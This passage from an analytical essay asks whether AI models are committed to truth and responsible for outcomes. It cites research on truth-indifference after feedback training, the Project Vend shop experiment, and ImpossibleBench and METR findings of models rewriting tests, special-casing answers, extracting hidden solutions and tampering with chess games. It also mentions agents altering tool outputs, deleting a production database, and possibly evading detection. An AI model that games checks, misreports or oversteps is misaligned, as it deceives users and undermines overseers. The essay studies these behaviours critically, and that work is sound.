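There is a bigger gap between these results and commitment. In the models' answers, Robin mostly follows the rule of asserting only what she believes, so she would say that the skywalk is *unsafe* despite the engineers' evidence. Haugeland's scientist has to be sincere and also let her evidence correct her beliefs. Every question was also about Robin, and a model could know what assertion requires of her without holding its own assertions to any such requirement, just as a forger knows exactly what a valid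 signature requires.

### Measuring indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for what people say when they don't care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) quantified this indifference to truth. They gave a model multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it assigned to a statement as its belief. Then they recorded whether its replies to a user presented the statement as true.

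The Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. To calculate *r*, the average belief in the statements the model claims are false is subtracted from the average belief in those it claims are true. This difference is divided by the standard deviation of all the beliefs and multiplied by √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of statements the model claims are true.

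Suppose a shop's chatbot gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to the statements that four phones have a certain feature. If it tells customers that the first two have it and the others don't, the two averages are 0.9 and 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.4 and *q* is 0.5, so *r* is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, and the index is 0. Other patterns of claims give different results:

| Claims about the four phones | Correlation | Index |
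|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 1 | 0 |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| yes, no, yes, no | 0 | 1 |
| no, no, yes, yes | −1 | 0 |

The last row describes a consistent liar, whose claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do.

Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction, and found that the index rose by 0.285.

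In a related test, the models helped people shop, and the researchers controlled what information each model had about the cheapest item. Before the training, Llama-3-8b claimed the item had the feature the customer wanted in 20.9 per cent of cases where it had no information about that feature, and in 11.8 per cent of cases where its information showed the item lacked it. After the training, those figures were 84.5 and 67.9 per cent. The researchers think the model was more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it, because its multiple-choice answers didn't change to match its claims.

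This is the clearest evidence against commitment in any of these experiments. The model had information that should have stopped it from making the claim, but made it anyway. However, the result concerns two small models that were rewarded for false encouragement during training, so it doesn't show that every trained model is indifferent to truth.

The index is also undefined for a chatbot that says yes about every phone, because there is no second average to subtract, even though such a chatbot is as indifferent as one could be. It measures only whether claims follow beliefs, so a model with completely mistaken beliefs can score a perfect 0 by reporting them sincerely. It also sorts claims into true and false, so saying "probably" does not improve a model's score.

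If a model is 70 per cent confident about each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly. But if it states every answer flatly, it will mislead its users 15 times without warning. DeVilling blames this overconfident delivery on training that rewards answers for pleasing human raters, who tend to prefer confident and complete replies to admissions of ignorance.

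That account of such training is plausible, but DeVilling offers no experiment to support it, and developers don't have to reward only what raters enjoy. DeVilling's own remedy is to reward models for matching their expressed confidence to their evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol made few empty promises, which suggests that training can reduce bluffing a good deal.

If developers succeed, the index will fall. That would remove a reason to think that models are indifferent to truth, but it wouldn't give us much reason to think that they care about it, because a thermometer's display also follows its internal state and a thermometer doesn't care about truth.

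### Values to hold as one's own

Some developers want training to shape a model's character as well as its accuracy. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have and which it uses to train them. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to laying down rules, and it hopes Claude will hold the document's values as its own. It answers the objection that these values came from training by pointing out that everyone's character comes from somewhere.

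A hope of this kind shows what the company is aiming for, but not whether the training worked. Anthropic seems to accept this. It acknowledges in the document that its training methods are imperfect, and says it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on the document shaped that endorsement.

The specification could still come true, and a model's response to an error in the constitution would show whether it had. Suppose the constitution contained a false statement about how Claude works, and a model found evidence against it. A model that had only learned to match the document would repeat the statement, while one that held honesty as its own standard would point out the mistake, even when a user quoted the document as an authority.

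Anthropic's request to hear about such disagreements doesn't show that a model that disagrees is only following instructions. Parents also teach their children to question them. The model would still have to find the document's mistakes itself, because an instruction to disagree doesn't identify them. If the model's objections kept turning out to be correct, and it dropped the ones that someone showed were mistaken, it would be hard to explain them as recitation.

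Anthropic deliberately wants Claude to follow a few rules whatever the arguments against them. For example, Claude is never to help anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, even if it can't answer an argument for doing so. That is sensible, because a persuasive case for making such a weapon is much more likely to be a trick than to be right. People make similar resolutions, such as never driving after drinking, however good the excuse. But Claude's firmness about these prohibitions is little evidence that it holds them as its own, because a model that had learned only to refuse would be just as firm.

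Testing whether a model owns a value requires cases where the value could lead to different answers as the facts change. Researchers could borrow the method of Trhlik and colleagues and give a model the same seemingly misleading statistic in a news article, a school essay and a video script. In some versions the user would be eager to keep the statistic, and in others it would turn out to be accurate. The results would favour ownership if the model objected in every setting when the statistic was misleading, even when objecting spoiled the piece it was writing, and withdrew the objection when the statistic proved accurate. If it objected only when the user seemed likely to be grateful, it would be following the user's approval instead.

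## Does being judged by outcomes give an agent responsibility?

Running a shop produces a measurable profit or loss, whereas a chatbot's opinions seldom have measurable results. In 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a version of Claude, named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people stacked the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first, and that mischievous staff talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" if it were going into the vending business.

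One might call an agent whose results everyone can see accountable, but people use that word for three different relations. Suppose a customer pays for a cube that never arrives, and the week's profit looks better because Claudius never bought it. If Anthropic adjusts or replaces Claudius according to its profit, it is correcting the agent by results, but it will find nothing to correct this week. If the customer complains and somebody owes her an explanation and a refund, she is holding somebody to account. Claudius would be taking responsibility if it noticed the missing cube and put things right, even though nobody had complained and the refund would reduce the week's profit.

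Only taking responsibility would satisfy Haugeland, whose later work, as its editor notes, treats social arrangements as not enough.

### A shop that made more money

The shop did much better in its second phase, with few weeks at a loss. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius software that showed what each item had cost, and told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting any. Anthropic says this last change was among the most effective, and that it had rediscovered that bureaucracy matters.

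None of these changes required Claudius to mind losing money. Anthropic replaced the model that had sold the cubes too cheaply, so that model didn't learn to charge more. A much simpler program can also get good results. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five language-model agents in a simulation where they managed a network of vending machines and had to pay for every restocking visit. Four of them did worse than a program that controlled stock by fixed rules. Nobody would say this program took responsibility for the machines. Poor results don't show irresponsibility either, since conscientious shopkeepers sometimes go bankrupt.

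Anthropic also tried to put pressure on Claudius by giving it a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price of an item. Someone looking only at discounts would have thought the shop had become much stricter. Cash probably wasn't trying to improve the discount figure, since it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash.

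An agent can also misread a bad result and so fail to correct its mistake. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a simulated business in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine, announced that the business had closed, and then found that it was still paying fees. The fees were good evidence that the business was still open, but the model did not revise its conclusion and instead sent an email headed "EMERGENCY" about unauthorised charges. Newer models may rarely make this kind of error.

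### When the score and the standard conflict

As long as Claudius can raise its profit only by serving customers well, we can't tell whether it cares about the customers or the profit. The missing cube would let us tell, because leaving it missing would raise the profit but cheat the customer.

Chess is a clearer case. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued that nobody can win a game without playing it, or play it while breaking its rules. MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, accepts this for games like chess, whose rules specify every permissible move. A player who shifts a knight while her opponent is looking away may get the point in the tournament table, but she hasn't won at chess. Haugeland would agree, since he thought the rules determine what a knight is.

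In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some reasoning models, when playing against a much stronger chess engine, tried to win by interfering with the game instead of finding better moves. An agent that cares only about the recorded result would be just as satisfied with a win typed in before the first move. Such an agent isn't yet playing chess, even when it happens to make only legal moves. Games where cheating would bring the win are the strongest test of Haugeland's claim, because that is when a player's resolve not to accept an illegal position matters most.

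*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created a similar conflict in programming. Programmers check code with unit tests, which run it on a particular input and compare the output with the expected answer. The researchers took 103 self-contained programming problems and 349 repairs to real software projects, and altered the tests to contradict the written description of the task. For example, a model might have to write a function that identifies prime numbers, but one test would pass only if the function classed 7 as not prime. In one version of each task they changed a single expected answer, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one.

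The models were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could pass only by violating the description, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated. GPT-5, the most capable of the eight models, passed 76 per cent of the software repairs with one altered answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the self-contained problems with one altered answer.

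Some models rewrote the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that made an exception for the exact case in the test, or that counted how often the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text so that two contradictory tests would both pass, which is hard to see as a misunderstanding. Claude Opus 4.1 justified the wrong behaviour as keeping the software compatible with older versions, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had invented an excuse or misread the task.

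A low pass rate isn't necessarily a sign of honesty, since a model that tried to cheat and failed gets the same score as one that stopped and explained. The high rates are more informative, because a programmer who understood that the tests were wrong, and cared whether the program worked, would not have submitted most of these solutions.

### What makes a model speak up

How often the models cheated depended heavily on the instructions. On the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the researchers asked only for a function that matched the description and told the models not to modify the tests. When the researchers also told them to examine the tests critically, and to stop and explain if one was flawed, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent.

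Obedience to the user doesn't explain GPT-5's behaviour either, because it cheated on 54 per cent of the software repairs with contradictory tests even under strict instructions. Looser instructions raised this only to 66 per cent, although the loosest also asked it to pass all the tests, an order that an employee might follow too. Zhong and colleagues found that models often cheated more when they had tools for running and editing code, and suspect that this is because developers mostly train them with such tools. If so, GPT-5 may have learned to try to pass tests whenever it worked in conditions like those in which passing had earned it a reward.

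Some models cheated much less when they could stop and ask for human intervention. Normally, a model that failed the tests was told so and had to continue. In another set of runs, the researchers let models end the task at once by asking for help from a human. On the repairs with contradictory tests, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

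GPT-5 and o3 could often recognise that something was wrong, which is the first of the five marks of commitment, but they were much worse at refusing to go along with it while the failure messages kept coming. This is partly excusable, because people also give in when their managers reject every honest report. But the models could have asked for help, which carried no penalty and was an approved way to finish. If Anthropic gave Claudius a button for reporting missing orders, it might press the button every time, and we still wouldn't know what it would do if reporting an order meant missing its sales target.

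### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

Cheating can also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June, METR (2026) reported that when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

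METR counts it as cheating if a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to a task. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

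METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The scoring software had accepted the cheating, so people had to decide what the tasks were meant to require and whether the model had done it. They refused to trust a number that their own procedure had produced, which is a small example of the responsibility Haugeland described.

If the three estimates agreed for a future model, that might be because the model was committed and didn't cheat, or because its cheating went undetected. METR warns that much less misbehaviour in a future model could be a reason for more concern, since the model might have learned to evade detection. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and that OpenAI had caught incidents through its monitoring and reported them.

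### People cheat too

The baseball player Rogers Hornsby claimed that somebody had cheated in each of the 2,259 major-league games he played. MacRae thinks those were still baseball games. In sports such as baseball and hockey, officials penalise some violations and let play continue, and they inevitably miss others. A pitcher who gets away with an illegal pitch has cheated, but he has still pitched. If his team wins, MacRae would call the victory debased but still valid.

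A shop is more like baseball than chess in this respect. If Claudius kept the money for one missing cube, it would still be running a shop, though dishonestly. But a function that wrongly classifies 7 as not prime isn't the function the user asked for. So whether an agent that cheats is still playing depends on whether the violation leaves enough of the activity intact.

Cheats can also be committed to most of the rules they play by. Oliver Leaman, whom MacRae discusses, points out that a cheat wants an advantage within the game, so he doesn't want to destroy it. A pitcher who doctors the ball will still protest if the other team doesn't run the bases in order. He may also be honest when he plays cards with his daughter. So his cheating doesn't show that he is incapable of caring about rules.

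Likewise, GPT-5's cheating on 54 per cent of a set of impossible tasks doesn't prove that it could never be committed to writing correct programs. But we have better reasons to believe that the pitcher is capable of commitment. People have often kept to a standard when it meant losing, and some have confessed to cheating that nobody had noticed, so we can see a person's cheating as a lapse. *ImpossibleBench* contains no comparable evidence about GPT-5, since the model cheated least when it was explicitly asked to be honest or when being honest gave it a way to finish the task.

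Claudius did sometimes respond when people objected. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and Cash were ready to agree. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan and apologised. Few human shopkeepers would have known about that law, so the mistake means little. A better test would be whether Cash looked up the law the next time somebody proposed an unusual contract.

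Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When somebody pointed out that it had no authority to hire, it backed down and said the offer would have needed the CEO's approval anyway. Anthropic describes this as passing the buck. People also avoid responsibility this way.

### Who loses the deposit?

Complaints work better when the person complaining can impose a penalty. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes three ways to make this possible: the person or company behind the agent could be fully liable, every agent could carry insurance, or agents could post cryptocurrency as collateral for any damage they cause. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing resources and forfeit them if they break a contract.

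*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) finds a precedent in Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund to trade with, called a *peculium*, and the owner's liability for the slave's business was limited to that fund. An AI agent could have registered capital or insurance that played a similar role. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would instead tie every agent to a legal person in real time. It also argues that a company can't excuse itself by saying its agent was unpredictable, because unpredictability is part of the risk the company knowingly took.

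*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of such a deposit, in which a company backs specific promises about its agent with money. Anthropic might promise, for example, that Claudius would pay only suppliers on an approved list. Software would record each payment, and a blockchain (a shared ledger designed to be very hard to alter) would hold the deposit and a digital fingerprint of the records. A user who suspected a violation would file a claim and put up a bond, to discourage frivolous claims. An independent verifier would then check the records. If Claudius had broken the promise, or if Anthropic failed to produce matching records within three days, the user would receive a fixed payment.

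In tests on three collections of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8 per cent when the agents' software kept clearer records of what users had authorised. The system wrongly flagged a violation in about 7 per cent of cases. It can enforce only rules that a program can check from the records, so it could enforce a list of approved suppliers but not a promise to charge fair prices.

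The penalty in this system falls on the company. Suppose the payment for each violation is $100. With a detection rate of 63.6 per cent, a violation would cost the company $63.60 on average, even if users filed a claim every time. That gives the company a reason to build a more careful agent, but the agent itself loses nothing. Similarly, after Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database in 2025, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund, which the agent had no means to pay.

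Claudius did have a stake of a kind, because under its original instructions, which Willison quotes in a post also called *Project Vend*, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It still sold tungsten cubes at a loss. Describing bankruptcy as a rule of the business isn't enough to make it matter to the agent.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* reports an argument that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, and that others could deter systems that owned some. But losing property is a setback only to someone who wants it or can use it for something else. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training its models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Losing its customers might be a bigger setback to such an agent than losing its money.

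It is also hard to say which agent would bear the penalty. The name Claudius passed from one model to another, so a fine for the first model's mistakes could have fallen on its successor. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* notes that an agent could also copy itself and obtain new credentials to escape a sanction. It discusses registering agents under lasting identities, which would at least show which agent owed the money.

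Developers could try to build an agent that worked to keep its deposit, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that an agent that valued its own money could have a dangerous conflict of interest with the people it worked for. Such an agent might also hide violations, because it would lose the deposit only if somebody proved one. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of a breach in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered what their tools returned. An agent that wanted to protect its deposit would have a similar reason to alter the delivery record for the missing cube.

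People also hide mistakes to avoid fines, so a penalty doesn't guarantee that they'll take responsibility either. They can also take responsibility without facing a penalty. A shop assistant on a fixed wage might run after a customer to return her forgotten change, even though the assistant would lose nothing by staying behind the counter.
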